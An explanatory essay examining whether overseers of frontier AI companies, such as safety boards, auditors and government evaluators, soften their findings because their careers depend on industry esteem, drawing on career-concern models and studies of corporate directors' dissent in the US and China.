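# When AI overseers depend on the esteem of the industry they oversee

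## Who oversees AI companies, and what it means to depend on their esteem

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. The people who check these companies are members of safety boards that the companies set up, outside auditors who test models and inspect internal practices, and government officials. Few people understand the technology well enough to do this work, and many of those who do have worked at the companies, have friends there or would like a job there. People who need the industry's good opinion to get their next job may go easy on it. No published study appears to have measured that effect in AI, so most of the evidence comes from outside AI: corporate boards, government regulators, scientific peer review and industries that inspect themselves.

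The companies are recruiting such people now. In early December 2026, the White House published voluntary commitments by six AI companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, about four weeks after the announcement, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January to review the company's compliance.

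### Three kinds of overseer

An *overseer* is anyone whose job is to check an AI company and report or act on what they find, whether on a board, in an audit body or in government.

A *lab safety board* is a body inside or attached to an AI company with some formal say over safety. At OpenAI this is the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. According to OpenAI, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations of major new models, and it can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say in a Fortune (2025) article whether it had ever delayed a model. He later testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring. Anthropic's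 Long-Term Benefit Trust is less directly involved in decisions about models. Its trustees elect and can remove members of the company's board, and Anthropic says that their appointees now form a majority. The board chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Trustees can therefore respond to a bad safety finding mainly by changing the directors, who make the decisions about models.

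Outside auditors and evaluators have, in principle, the widest brief. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a full audit, in which the auditor uses non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Most work so far has been narrower. Evaluators have usually tested a model through an external interface before release (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*), and only a few embedded evaluators have had access comparable to an employee's. The company normally picks the auditor. Under an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits from 2028, developers will still hire their own auditors. California will approve *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that assess AI systems, but will not require companies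 to use one. An auditor with a bad finding can publish it as far as the contract allows, and can take it to a senior safety executive, the company's board or a government body if the terms provide for that, but somebody else has to act to stop a release.

Government overseers range from technical staff to prosecutors. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI systems for the federal government, according to Tech Policy Press, and Britain has its AI Security Institute. Governments hire the staff of both institutes, but their access to models can depend on a company's consent. In May 2026, for example, Microsoft signed agreements with both to have its models tested, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Other officials check whether a company keeps the law or its promises. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware secured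 20 concessions from OpenAI before they let it restructure. Officials' power to act on a bad finding varies widely. OpenAI risks penalties under a California statute if it breaks one of its own published safety frameworks, while the White House task force that negotiated the December deadlines has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). When the companies agreed to the underlying accord in September, President Trump told reporters that they would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

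### What reputational dependence is

An *audience* is a group whose opinion of an overseer affects the overseer's future. The industry, the public, the courts and an academic field can each be an audience. *Reputational dependence* means that an overseer's later jobs, invitations and standing depend mainly on one audience's opinion.

Someone's *outside option* is the best career still open to them if the AI industry never hires or honours them again. The worse they consider that career compared with the one they were hoping for, the more heavily they depend on the industry.

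This definition describes only an overseer's position, and a heavily dependent overseer may still be scrupulous. It also leaves open whether the industry dislikes strict overseers. If AI companies admired the people who caught their mistakes, the desire for their esteem would make oversight stricter. The claim that dependence weakens oversight therefore needs further premises about how the industry treats strict overseers and whether overseers expect that treatment, and any of these could turn out false.

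Most written rules about independence concern money, which is a separate matter from esteem. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies choose and pay their own evaluators, who then have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. The paper compares this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the banks whose securities they rated and could lose them to a rival that gave higher ratings. It proposes a separately run fund that collects the fees and assigns the evaluators. Companies would then no longer pay evaluators directly, but an individual evaluator might still hope to work for the company. An organization can also depend on one company's money while its members' careers lie elsewhere. Meta is the sole contributor to the trust that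 finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. Just Security calls this a vulnerability but judges that it has not compromised the board's independence.

Owning shares in a company gives an overseer a financial interest in its market value. Many frontier AI experts hold such shares, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that nobody who leads an audit directly hold shares in the company being audited. A former employee who has left the field for good but cannot yet sell shares in a private company has a large financial interest in it, but does not need the industry's esteem. Anthropic designed its Trust to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company, but a trustee may still want to work in the industry later.

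Overseers also depend on AI developers for permission, because developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Researchers who probe those models risk losing access, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem in audits. Even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may suspect that future work or continued access does. The need for permission may well grow, because evaluators such as Apollo Research (2026) argue that rigorous checks will soon require deeper access than they have. Some groups depend on it less than others. Buck, writing about the research group Redwood Research, said that being shut out of official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A legal right of access would end this kind of dependence, but an inspector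 who wants a job at the developer would still depend on its esteem.

Shared belief is the hardest to separate from esteem because the two so often occur together. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, along with similar schools of thought about the risks of AI. They accept that evaluators have views, as long as those views don't settle the finding in advance. But people can share a lab's beliefs without depending on it. A rich, retired engineer who thinks exactly as the lab's founders do wants nothing from them, but might honestly not see a flaw. A sceptic who shares none of the lab's outlook but needs a job there would probably see the flaw and have a reason to describe it gently.

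An overseer can also depend on esteem alone. For example, a junior government inspector might have a state salary, no shares in the company, a legal right to enter its premises and a low opinion of its safety work, but still want to be on its research staff in two years. This inspector would not be breaking any rules about payment, shareholdings or access.

The word "one" in the definition matters as much as "mainly", because an overseer with several audiences can lose one and keep a career. Brundage and colleagues expect independent auditors to be credible because their reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. That is plausible when an auditor's future depends on investors, insurers and officials who rely on the findings, since they lose out when the auditor misses something. Concern for one's reputation is harmless, even useful, with an audience like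 that. It would become a problem if the auditor's only audience were the companies under inspection.

Rival AI companies may form one audience or several. If Google would happily hire an evaluator whom OpenAI resented, the evaluator has two audiences, and competition between the companies gives some protection. If staff move between companies and compare notes on people, a bad reputation at one may hurt the evaluator at another. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff, and according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Both points make a single audience more likely, but they don't settle the question, because people who know each other well can disagree about a colleague.

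### Four invented overseers

A 28-year-old evaluator might test models for a nonprofit and hope to join a lab in a few years. She owns no shares and no AI company pays her salary, but her reputational dependence is strong. The people who will read her application are colleagues of the people whose models she tests, and she is too new to have a reputation with anyone else. Ordinary software firms might hire her at reasonable pay, but that isn't the career she wants. If she decided she would rather work in insurance, most of the dependence would vanish without any change in her present job.

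A tenured professor advises a public body on AI risk and publishes in a field where lab employees review some of his papers. His salary doesn't depend on their opinion of him, but his standing partly does, since reviewers affect which papers appear, and lab staff may also influence who gets invited to speak and where his students find work. As long as most reviewers work elsewhere, he can also earn standing from the rest of the field, so he falls short of the definition. In a specialty where lab staff wrote most of the papers and most of the reviews, his standing would depend on them even though his job did not. If his research requires access to unreleased models, he also depends on the labs for that access, which tenure does not protect.

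The retired judge on a lab's safety board does not depend on the industry's esteem, though she may look the most compromised of the four because the company pays her a fee and supplies nearly every document she reads. Her career is behind her, and her standing rests with lawyers and other judges, who are unlikely to think less of her for holding up a product. She could become dependent if she grew attached to the seat or began to want others like it, because she would then need the good opinion of whoever decides on her next term. Short terms would make this worse, and Anthropic's original plan for its Trust gave trustees one-year terms.

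The last case is a civil servant with a guaranteed post who inspects models for a regulator. If he means to stay until he retires, he has no reputational dependence on the industry, because his outside option is the job he already has. If he plans to leave for a better-paid position at a lab, annoying that lab could hurt his chances. His situation then begins to resemble that of the 28-year-old, except that he keeps his post if the lab doesn't hire him.

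His plan is an example of the *revolving door*, the movement of people in either direction between a regulator or auditor and the firms it oversees. *Capture* occurs when an overseer comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's, and it can grow out of shared identity and friendship as well as hopes of a job. A *cooling-off period* is a fixed time after leaving an oversight post during which a person may not work for, or lobby on behalf of, those they oversaw. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for moves in both directions between auditors and AI companies, though they concede that the small number of experts may make long ones impractical. A cooling-off period would delay the civil servant and the young evaluator, but it would not affect the professor or the judge, since neither is looking for a job at a lab.

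## The argument in five premises, with a worked example

Getting from the 28-year-old evaluator's dependence on the labs' esteem to a conclusion about whom to appoint takes five premises:

1. The careers of people who oversee AI companies depend mainly on one community, made up of the industry and those close to it.
2. That community thinks less of strict overseers.
3. Overseers foresee this and soften their findings.
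4. Nothing else, such as public blame, the law or conscience, offsets the softening.
5. Oversight loses more from the softening than it gains from insiders' expertise.

If the first four premises are true, oversight is weaker than it would be if the same people wanted nothing from the industry. But nobody can appoint those people without their ambitions, and the realistic alternative to an insider is often someone who knows less. To use invented figures, suppose an insider would recognise 90% of the serious flaws in a model and report 60% of those, or 54% of the total. An outsider who recognised 40% and reported them all would do worse. If the insider reported only 40% of the flaws they recognised, the total would fall to 36% and the outsider would be the better choice. The conclusion that oversight should be staffed differently therefore depends on the fifth premise. Even if that premise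 is true, a company or government might prefer to keep the insiders and change their incentives.

Career records could refute the claim that overseers depend on one community by showing that people who leave audit bodies and public institutes routinely find good jobs in insurance or universities, or that one lab readily hires people whom another resents.

The claim that the industry thinks less of strict overseers would fail if AI companies hired critics at least as often as equally able people who had criticised less. The comparison has to hold ability equal because a good evaluator finds more flaws and also deserves more job offers. Research on company directors shows the same uncertainty. Fama and Jensen expected vigilance to improve a director's reputation, while Levit and Malenko showed that docility can improve it.

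Researchers could test whether overseers soften their findings by giving the same evidence about a model to assessors who hope to join a lab and to assessors who don't. If both groups wrote equally severe reports, that would count heavily against the premise.

The premise that nothing offsets the softening is the most vulnerable, since one strong counterweight would refute it. Public embarrassment could be one. A scandal over personal misconduct by fewer than 1% of staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, measurably affected its investigations and enforcement, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026). So a regulator's public reputation can affect its core work, but that reflects an agency's concern for its name, and the premise is about officials' concern for their next jobs.

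A company could test the last premise by having insiders and outsiders examine a test model planted with known flaws, then counting how many flaws each group found and reported. If insiders reported more in total, the case for replacing them would fail, even if they had withheld some of the flaws they found.

### Working for the next employer

Economists use the term *career concerns* for the effect of someone's future prospects on their present work. The standard model comes from *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999). In this model, neither the employers nor the worker knows how able the worker is. Output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total and pay the worker the output they expect in the next period, so extra effort today makes the worker look abler and raises later wages. Employers know this and allow for it (Wolitzky, 2024, *Reputation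 in Markets*, MIT lecture slides). The worker still has to keep up the effort, because employers would mistake a drop in effort for a lack of ability.

This pressure is greatest early in a career. Suppose one period's output is as informative as everything employers knew beforehand. After one period, that output has half the weight in their estimate of the worker, but after nine periods, each period's output has only a tenth. An evaluator's first few reports could therefore affect her prospects far more than another report would affect those of someone with thirty years of experience. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some of Holmström's mathematics in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

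In this model, career concerns are useful because they lead the worker to produce more of the output employers want. An AI overseer's work is supposed to benefit the public, but the overseer's next employer may be the company under inspection. Career concerns could then push the overseer to supply whatever that company values, which might be rigour or tact.

Strictness can also damage a reputation for competence without offending anybody. Wolitzky describes Scharfstein and Stein's argument about financial advisers who want to look clever. If everyone believes that one asset is the better buy, an adviser with private evidence for the other has a reason to keep quiet, because clever advisers mostly recommend the favourite. Similarly, if nearly everyone at a lab considers a model safe, an evaluator who disagrees may look bad at the job.

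### Honest advisers who hold back

Even an adviser who cares only about good decisions can have a reason to give bad advice to protect her reputation, as Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness*. He imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker may start to think she is racist and discount her advice on everything else. She therefore has a reason to support affirmative action against her own judgment, so that policy makers will follow her good advice in future.

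In Morris's model, an adviser receives a private signal that the right answer is 0 or 1. The signal is usually correct. A good adviser wants the decision maker to get the answer right, while a biased one always pushes towards 1. The adviser recommends 0 or 1, the decision maker acts, everyone learns the right answer, and then the two face a second decision.

Suppose the decision maker thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or biased, the signal is right three times in four, and biased advisers always say 1. By Morris's formulas, saying 1 lowers the estimated chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 43% if she turns out to be right, and to 20% if she turns out to be wrong. Saying 0 raises it to 100% even if she is wrong, because a biased adviser would never say 0. When the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, the temptation to say 0 becomes so strong that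 her first recommendation conveys no information.

An AI evaluator's incentives depend largely on which bias people suspect. If labs think that some evaluators are hostile to AI, a fair-minded evaluator who raises an alarm will look a little more hostile, even if the alarm is correct. If the public thinks that evaluators are biased toward the labs, a clean report looks suspicious, and the same evaluator has a reason to exaggerate the risks. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) complicates this by showing that, in some circumstances, unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputation.

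Morris drew on an argument by Glenn Loury that helps explain why a community might distrust critics who share its values. The people most faithful to a community's values are usually also the ones who most want to stay in good standing. If people lose standing for making offensive remarks, those who make them anyway are more likely to be unfaithful to the community's values, and listeners can reasonably infer this. So researchers at a lab might sincerely care about safety and still doubt the good faith of an outsider who criticises their safety work.

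Several things weaken Morris's result. If the adviser can later prove what she saw, her concern for reputation can keep her honest. This suggests that evaluators are less likely to withhold a recorded, repeatable failure than a general judgement that a company is careless. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is also harder to silence. Information is certain to be lost only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so an evaluator might report a catastrophic danger even if she would keep quiet about a minor flaw. Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and can help the decision maker identify them. Morris found that these benefits may or may not outweigh the harm.

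*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) reaches a bleaker conclusion, using the example of a car mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not which repairs the cars needed.

After enough new engines in a row, motorists will assume the mechanic is bad and stay away. Suppose that happens after 100. A good mechanic who has just fitted his 99th in a row will then give the next car a tune-up whatever it needs, to prove he is not a bad mechanic. Motorists can work this out, so they already stay away after 99. The same reasoning then applies after 98, then 97, and so on. If the mechanic cares enough about the future, he gets almost no business, even when bad mechanics are very rare.

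*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) gives the conditions under which this happens. Clients must be able to walk away, and any action by the expert that would make them want to stay must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad expert. Telling motorists how past repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. The result fails if motorists think it likely enough that the mechanic is someone who would do the right repair whatever the consequences.

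A lab that picks its own auditor can stop hiring them. An auditor who has rightly failed four models in a row may look like one who fails everything, and may be tempted to pass the fifth. A government inspector with a legal right of entry doesn't have this problem. Even for auditors the comparison is loose, because motorists want an honest repair, while a lab might prefer a lenient audit. It is also loose because labs need audits repeatedly, and Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run aims.

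Regulated firms can also influence which of an official's mistakes become known. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk* (Leaver 2002) models regulators on short contracts who want to impress future employers. Firms publicise the quality of decisions that go against them, so a regulator who wants to hide mistakes decides in the firms' favour more often. This regulator can be public-spirited and need not want a job with those firms. The published version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, reports data on US state utility commissions that are consistent with the model. Longer terms of office went with more frequent reviews of electricity prices and lower household bills.

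### Two audiences

So far each expert has had one main audience. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013) found that the effect of adding a second audience with opposite wishes, as a counterweight to the first, depends on what each audience can see. In one example, a manager reports to a finance director and a marketing director. The manager does two tasks in each period and can do each one the way finance prefers, the way marketing prefers, or as a compromise. Both directors care about both tasks. The manager naturally leans towards one side and finds it burdensome to work the other side's way, but the directors don't know which side the manager leans towards.

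If both directors see both tasks, concern for reputation never makes the manager worse off in the long run and can support a compromise. If each director sees only one task, the manager is tempted to please each director on the task that director sees. Both directors expect this and don't value the manager's work any more highly for it, so the effort is wasted.

Suppose a director values a task at 1 if the manager does it that director's way, 0.8 if the manager compromises and 0 otherwise. Compromising lowers the manager's payoff by 0.3 per task, and working against the manager's own leaning lowers it by 0.5. By the paper's formulas, a manager who ignores reputation earns 2 per period. A sufficiently patient manager can earn 2.6 by compromising when both directors see everything, but only 1.5 by trying to please each one separately.

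An evaluator who sends a lab a gentle private report and gives the public a sterner summary is in the second situation. Publishing the full report would let both audiences judge the same work. If that is impossible, Bar-Isaac and Deb suggest that it may be best to give up on one audience and focus on the other. For an overseer, that could mean never working in the industry.

Mixed audiences also make it unclear what counts as a good reputation, as the same economists point out in *What is a good reputation?* (2014). A stronger reputation for some quality can help up to a point and then hurt. *Horizontal reputation* cites Bouvard and Levy's result that certifiers, who vouch for sellers' products and need to attract both sellers and buyers, earn most with a middling reputation for accuracy. An AI auditor who needs labs as clients and insurers as readers might likewise be tempted to be only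 moderately accurate.

### A worked example: whether to report a danger

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. An overseer suspects that a model is dangerous and thinks the probability that it really is dangerous is `q`. She must either report the danger or stay silent. Six quantities affect her choice:

- `w` is the industry's weight in her future, from 0 to 1. The public has the remaining weight, `1 − w`.
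- `C` is the esteem she loses in the industry by reporting. If the industry honours people who raise alarms, `C` is negative.
- `F` is what a false alarm costs her.
- `d` is the chance that a real danger comes out anyway if she conceals it.
- `L` is the public blame she suffers if it does.
- `v` is the value she herself puts on being right.

If she reports, she gains `v` when the danger is real and loses `F` when it isn't. Either way she pays `wC` in lost esteem. If she stays silent, she suffers only when the danger is real and comes out, and the blame counts in proportion to the public's weight in her future. Her expected payoffs are:

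```
Reporting:       qv − (1 − q)F − wC
Staying silent:  −q(1 − w)dL
```

She reports when the first is larger than the second. Collecting the terms that contain `q` gives:

```
q[(1 − w)dL + v + F] > F + wC
```

The probability above which she reports is therefore:

```
q* = (F + wC) / ((1 − w)dL + v + F)
```

Let `L` be 10, `d` be 0.5, and `v` and `F` both be 1. The table gives her threshold when the industry punishes alarms, is indifferent to them, or honours them.

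| Industry's weight (`w`) | Punishes alarms (`C` = 4) | Indifferent (`C` = 0) | Honours alarms (`C` = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | above 1: never reports | 0.33 | 0.07 |

In an industry that punishes alarms, an overseer who gives the industry's esteem a weight of 0.2 reports a danger once she is 30% sure of it. At 0.5 she waits until she is 67% sure. With these numbers, she never reports if the weight is above two-thirds, so at 0.8 she would stay silent even if she were certain.

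Other factors can bring the threshold back down. If the overseer with a weight of 0.8 valued being right at 5 instead of 1, her threshold would fall to 60%. The threshold also depends on how likely the overseer thinks a concealed danger is to come out. At a weight of 0.5, an overseer who puts that chance below one in five never reports, while one who is sure the danger will come out reports at 43%.

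The overseer's complete silence also depends on the assumption that the industry resents correct alarms as much as false ones. If overseers lost esteem only for false alarms, the threshold at a weight of 0.8 would be 0.68. That is still high, but she would at least speak if she were certain.

An industry that honours alarms reverses the pattern. At a weight of 0.8 the threshold falls to 0.07, so the overseer reports dangers she thinks are almost certainly not there. A threshold that low makes sense only if missing a real danger harms society about fourteen times as much as a false alarm. That may well be true of a possible catastrophe, but for ordinary flaws such a low threshold produces far too many reports, and readers may stop taking them seriously.

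Dependence can do harm even when the industry is indifferent to alarms. In the middle column, the threshold rises from 0.14 to 0.33 because an overseer whose future depends on the industry has less to fear from public blame. With these numbers, dependence makes her more willing to report only if `C` is below about −0.7, meaning that the industry actively rewards alarms.

The sign of `C` therefore matters as much as the size of `w`, and that sign depends on how AI companies treat people who raise alarms.

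## Corporate boards and the price of dissent

Whether a community punishes strict overseers is easier to study in company directors than in AI evaluators, because researchers can count the board seats that directors gain and lose. Independent directors sit on a company's board without working for the company, and their job is to check its managers on behalf of the shareholders. Managers often influence who gets and keeps a seat. In the United States, about half of independent directors are executives of other companies, according to *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016). A director who is hard on one chief executive may therefore need another's support to get her next seat.

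The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that the job market would make directors stricter. In their view, directors use their seats to show other companies that they are good at controlling managers' decisions, and this signal is credible when the seat pays little. If they are right, the premise that the community thinks less of strict overseers is false for directors.

The evidence is mixed on whether directors gain board seats by doing their job well. Jiang and colleagues list several studies in which they did, for example after dismissing an underperforming chief executive. But *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2014) cites Helland's finding that directors of companies charged with fraud went on to gain seats, and Marshall's finding that directors who resigned over a disagreement lost seats over the next five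 years.

### How either reputation can pay

Levit and Malenko's model explains how both sets of findings could be right. In it, the boards of two identical companies each vote on whether to shift control from the manager to the shareholders, for example by no longer letting the chief executive chair the board. Some directors privately lean towards shareholders and others towards managers. After the votes, a director may happen to resign from either company, and whoever controls that company chooses the replacement. Shareholders want a director who will side with them, while managers want one who will leave them alone. Outsiders can't see how each director voted, but they can draw conclusions about the directors from which side won control.

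A director who wants a seat on a second company's board has to guess who will control appointments there. If she expects shareholders to be in charge, siding with shareholders in votes on her current board improves her chances. Those votes also help decide who controls appointments at her own company, which directors at the other company are trying to guess. If directors care enough about winning more seats, these expectations can be self-fulfilling, and the same two companies may end up with strict or docile boards depending only on what everyone expected.

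Career ambition then strengthens whichever pattern exists. Publishing individual votes has the same effect, because managers who want docile directors can see whom to avoid. Publishing evaluators' names beside their findings might likewise encourage or silence them, depending on whether the industry admires rigour.

A market that rewards strictness also has drawbacks. If the reward is large enough, even directors who favor managers will act strictly, and shareholders can no longer tell which directors are on their side. Directors may also take control away from a manager who would have used it well, just to look tough.

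Lel and Miller (2019), in a paper also called *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, tested the idea in 38 countries outside the United States. They looked for corporate events that revealed whether a director was friendly to shareholders, then followed the director's career. In common-law countries, which protect investors strongly, directors gained an average of 0.42 board seats after a friendly act, an increase of about 20%. Directors who acted against shareholders were more likely to lose their existing seat. Where investor protection was weak, the rewards for friendly acts were much smaller.

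According to a 2015 abstract of the study, directors in weakly governed countries lost seats because of a shareholder-friendly reputation. The 2019 summary mentions only the smaller rewards, so the evidence that these markets fail to reward strictness is firmer than the evidence that they punish it. In the worked example above, an industry indifferent to alarms did much less damage than one that punished them.

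Strict and docile directors may also find work at different companies. Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Director Reputation, CEO-Board Power, and the Dynamics of Board Interlocks*, proposed that powerful chief executives choose directors who have served on passive boards and keep out those who have served on active ones, while powerful boards do the opposite. Levit and Malenko count the study among those that found this pattern. Strict directors could then still have careers, but strict AI evaluators would have the same protection only if enough employers wanted them.

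*Set up for a Fall* summarises a series of studies in which James Westphal and Ithai Stern found that managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were much more likely to get a recommendation for a seat on another board where that chief executive served.

### Cold shoulders on other boards

A community can also punish people without taking away their jobs. *Keeping Directors In Line* (2003) studied "social distancing", an informal sanction in which directors keep a fellow director at arm's length. Westphal and Khanna surveyed directors and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies about how directors treated one another. They combined the answers with records of who had taken part in four kinds of governance change that gave boards more control over managers.

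Directors who had taken part in such a change experienced more social distancing on the other boards where they served, from people at companies the change had not affected. The distancing fell mainly on directors of low or medium status, and less on those at the top of the corporate elite.

The sanction also seems to have worked. Directors who had recently experienced social distancing, even only indirectly, were less likely to take part in further changes that threatened managers' interests. A community would therefore not need to punish many people to discourage the rest.

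This is unusually direct support for two of the premises, that the community thinks less of strict overseers and that overseers soften in response, but it is still a correlation. An abrasive director might both push for changes and annoy colleagues, so some of the coldness could be a reaction to the director's manner. The finding about status suggests that the 28-year-old evaluator, who has none, is more vulnerable to this pressure than an eminent professor.

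Sanctions like these did not stop American boards from becoming stricter. In *Defections from the Inner Circle*, Westphal and Zajac (1997) examined major US corporations over ten years and found that some chief executives who sat on other companies' boards defected from the network of corporate leaders who supported one another. The defections spread from company to company and helped increase boards' control over managers. They thought reciprocity explained the spread better than imitation or learning. If so, a community that runs on mutual favours can keep its members compliant for a long time and then change quickly once enough of them stop returning the favours.

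### Votes on Chinese boards

Most countries keep directors' votes secret, but since 2004 China has required listed companies to disclose which independent directors voted against a proposal or abstained, and why. Jiang and colleagues collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director dissented in either way. For their main results, they compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain what they found.

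Only about 6% of independent directors dissented at any time in those nine years, and 92% of the proposals they opposed passed anyway.

Younger directors dissented more, even though they had more of their careers ahead of them, which suggests that ambition did not make directors timid. Being ten years older lowered the probability of dissent by about 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 34% on these divided boards. Among directors whom the national press had mentioned favourably or neutrally, the same age difference lowered it by 22.5 points, from an average of about 46%. Directors with more board seats or more press coverage also dissented more.

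Other companies then modestly rewarded dissenters. Over the next three years, dissenters gained on average 0.15 more board seats elsewhere than colleagues on the same board who had not dissented. Little-known directors accounted for the gain, perhaps because other companies had more to learn about them.

Directors who dissented were more likely to lose their seats on that company's board. About 10.7% left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors, and 44.6% were reappointed, compared with 55.6%. The higher risk of early departure was significant only for younger and less prominent directors.

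Directors seem to have anticipated this. An independent director in China can serve at most two three-year terms at one company, so only those in their first term can be reappointed. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term directors on the same board. The difference remained when Jiang and colleagues accounted for how long each director had served on boards in the industry, which suggests that second-term directors didn't dissent more simply because they were better at spotting problems.

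The same study contains evidence that career concerns can make overseers either stricter or softer, depending on who controls their next job. Directors went easier on the company when its managers could still affect their reappointment, and were tougher when their career prospects lay outside the company. An evaluator who hopes to join the lab she is testing is in much the same position as a first-term director.

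Chinese directors also had more varied careers than American directors. Only 14% were executives of other companies, while 37% were academics and 28% were former officials or politicians. Jiang and colleagues infer that the directors' prospects depended more on the wider market than on chief executives. The study is therefore a good illustration of how overseers behave when they don't depend on a single community, but a weak test of what happens when they do.

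### Why another Chinese study found the opposite

*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018) followed 294 independent directors who had issued critical opinions on company decisions between 2005 and 2010. These directors held an average of 1.59 board seats in the year of the opinion and 1.02 two years later. Term limits would have caused part of that fall anyway, but the critics lost more seats and gained fewer new ones than directors who had issued only clean opinions.

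The two studies cover almost the same years, so the period explains little of the difference between their results. But they measure different acts. Jiang and colleagues point out that the opinions are not binding and combine the views of all the independent directors on a board, while a vote identifies an individual. The market can hardly reward a director for criticism it can't trace to that director. Du and colleagues also had only 138 critical opinions, and their main measure was a director's total number of seats, which falls when the director loses the seat at the criticised company. Jiang and colleagues counted new seats separately.

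The choice of comparison group probably matters more. Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with directors on the same board who stayed silent. Du and colleagues compared critics with directors across the market, and in this part of their analysis they did not adjust for differences between companies. The companies that received critical opinions were smaller, performed worse and more often had problems with their audits. Directors of such companies may lose standing whether or not they object.

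Both results could then be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that directors of healthy companies gain an average of 0.40 new seats, while on a troubled board objectors gain 0.25 and silent directors 0.10. Objectors would gain 0.15 more seats than their silent colleagues but 0.15 fewer than directors of healthy companies. For a director already on a troubled board, the comparison with her colleagues is the relevant one, because moving to a healthy company's board is not an option when she votes.

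Another explanation, from Du and colleagues, is that the people who approve of strict directors don't appoint them. When a critical opinion came out, the criticised company's share price fell by about 1% on average over three days. The shares of other companies where the critics served rose by about 0.3%, which suggests that investors were glad to have them. But a controlling shareholder often decides who sits on a Chinese board. In one analysis, critics were more likely than other directors to keep their seats at those other companies, but this advantage shrank as the controlling shareholder's influence grew.

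Public praise would likewise be of limited use to an AI evaluator. It could make her feel better about a strict report, but it would protect her career only if some of the people praising her could hire her, fund her work or appoint her to a post.

Findings on well-established directors also conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that directors with more board seats dissented more. Du and colleagues found that directors who sat on the boards of larger companies were less likely to issue critical opinions, and suggested that these directors had more to lose. So it is unclear whether success makes an overseer more willing to dissent.

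### The fear of a penalty

Evidence from China counts against the premise that nothing offsets the softening. In *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Ding and colleagues studied independent directors who had seen the regulator penalise another director in their board network for negligence. These directors became more likely to vote against management, and the effect lasted. It was stronger when the two directors shared personal characteristics, and when the observer's own company was more likely to face a penalty.

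The law had not changed for these directors, but the example of somebody they knew made their own risk more vivid. In the worked example above, this would raise the expected blame for concealing a danger and so lower the threshold for reporting it. It also mirrors Westphal and Khanna's finding, since a regulator can frighten overseers into speaking by making an example of someone, just as a community can frighten them into silence.

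Dissent may also protect directors from penalties. At companies that the authorities sanctioned, about 44% of independent directors were penalized too. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting lowered this probability to 31%, although the evidence is statistically weaker than for their main results. Lawyers were the most likely of any profession to dissent, perhaps because they understood the legal risk best and had the most to lose.

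Much of the effect of dissent came from how other institutions responded. A dissenting vote almost always led the securities regulator to investigate. The company's shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, and banks lent it less afterwards. An independent director who lost the vote could therefore still alert people with the power to act. An AI evaluator whose dissent reached no such people would run the same career risk for less benefit, and might reasonably decide not to dissent.

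### The American director network after 2000

Much of the research on social sanctions comes from a period when the same few people sat on many American boards. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) reports that in 1974, more than 90 people each served on at least five major corporate boards. That number fell to 61 by 2000 and to one by 2012, according to their LSE Business Review piece, *When board interlock fell apart, so did political moderation in the boardroom* (2017).

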